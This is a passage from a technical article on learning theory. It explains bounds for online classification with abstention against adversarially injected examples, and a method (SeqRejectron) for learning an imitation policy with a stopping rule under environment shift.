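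In general, the total grows by a factor of at most 1 + β per round and shrinks by at least a quarter with each mistake, so there are at most order βT mistakes. The bound on abstentions comes from considering the honest examples in a different order. Only about 2d/β examples in any history would cause an abstention if they came last. Since the honest examples arrive in random order, the ith one causes an abstention with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing these probabilities bounds the expected number of abstentions by order d/β, apart from a logarithmic factor that Blanchard and colleagues remove by giving older examples more weight. Setting β = √(d/T) balances the two bounds.

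As in the batch setting, the constants leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the upper bound on mistakes alone is about 21,500, while the lower bound on the total loss is about 3.

The reordering argument fails against an adaptive adversary, who chooses injections after seeing earlier honest examples and the learner's answers, because changing the order of the honest examples would change the injections. Blanchard and colleagues still obtain a bound of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dimension, for linear classifiers and other classes with enough structure. It is not known whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such an adversary when P is unknown.

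These results all require correct labels. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, also from November 2026, studies the case where there may be no perfect classifier.

### Deciding when to stop acting

Unlike a wrong classification, a wrong action can change the next input. If a car turns too sharply on ice, it may end up in a situation that its training data didn't cover. *Learning When to Stop* deals with such sequences of actions. Its learner must decide at every step whether to continue, but as in PQ learning, it sees unlabeled test data beforehand and gets no labels during the test.

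The learner imitates an expert, who need not be perfect. The training and test environments have the same possible situations, actions and costs, but an action may have different effects in each. The recordings from the test environment leave out the expert's actions, just as dashcam footage shows the road but not the driver's steering.

The learner outputs a policy and a stopping rule that depends only on what has happened so far in the episode. The guarantee limits two quantities:

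- The stopping rate is the probability that the learner stops before the end of an episode in the training environment.
- The regret is the policy's expected cost in the test environment before it stops, minus the expert's expected cost under the same stopping rule.

Stopping in the test environment carries no penalty, so a car that pulls over in a blizzard incurs no further loss. The paper also considers handing control to the expert instead, and the regret then covers the whole episode.

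The test recordings contain only situations that the expert reaches. After the learner first departs from the expert, it may reach situations that appear in none of the recordings, so SeqRejectron tries to stop by the first departure.

Suppose the expert's policy is one of a million candidates, each of which always takes the same action in a given situation. With a million recordings from each environment and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem limits the stopping rate to about 14.5% and the regret to about 14.5% of the highest possible cost of an episode. The number of steps in an episode affects these limits only through that highest possible cost.

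If no candidate matches the expert exactly, both limits include a term of order √Δ, where Δ is the probability that the best candidate departs from the expert at some point in an episode, in whichever environment this is more likely. More data can't remove this term, which is like the √η term for noisy labels in PQ learning.

Policies that choose actions at random need a different stopping rule, because two policies may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. SeqRejectron adds up the differences between their action probabilities over the episode and stops when the sum exceeds a fixed threshold. In the game Space Invaders, with handovers in 5% of training episodes, this rule closed 68% of the gap between the learner and the expert. A rule that counted only the steps where the policies' most likely actions differed closed 4%.
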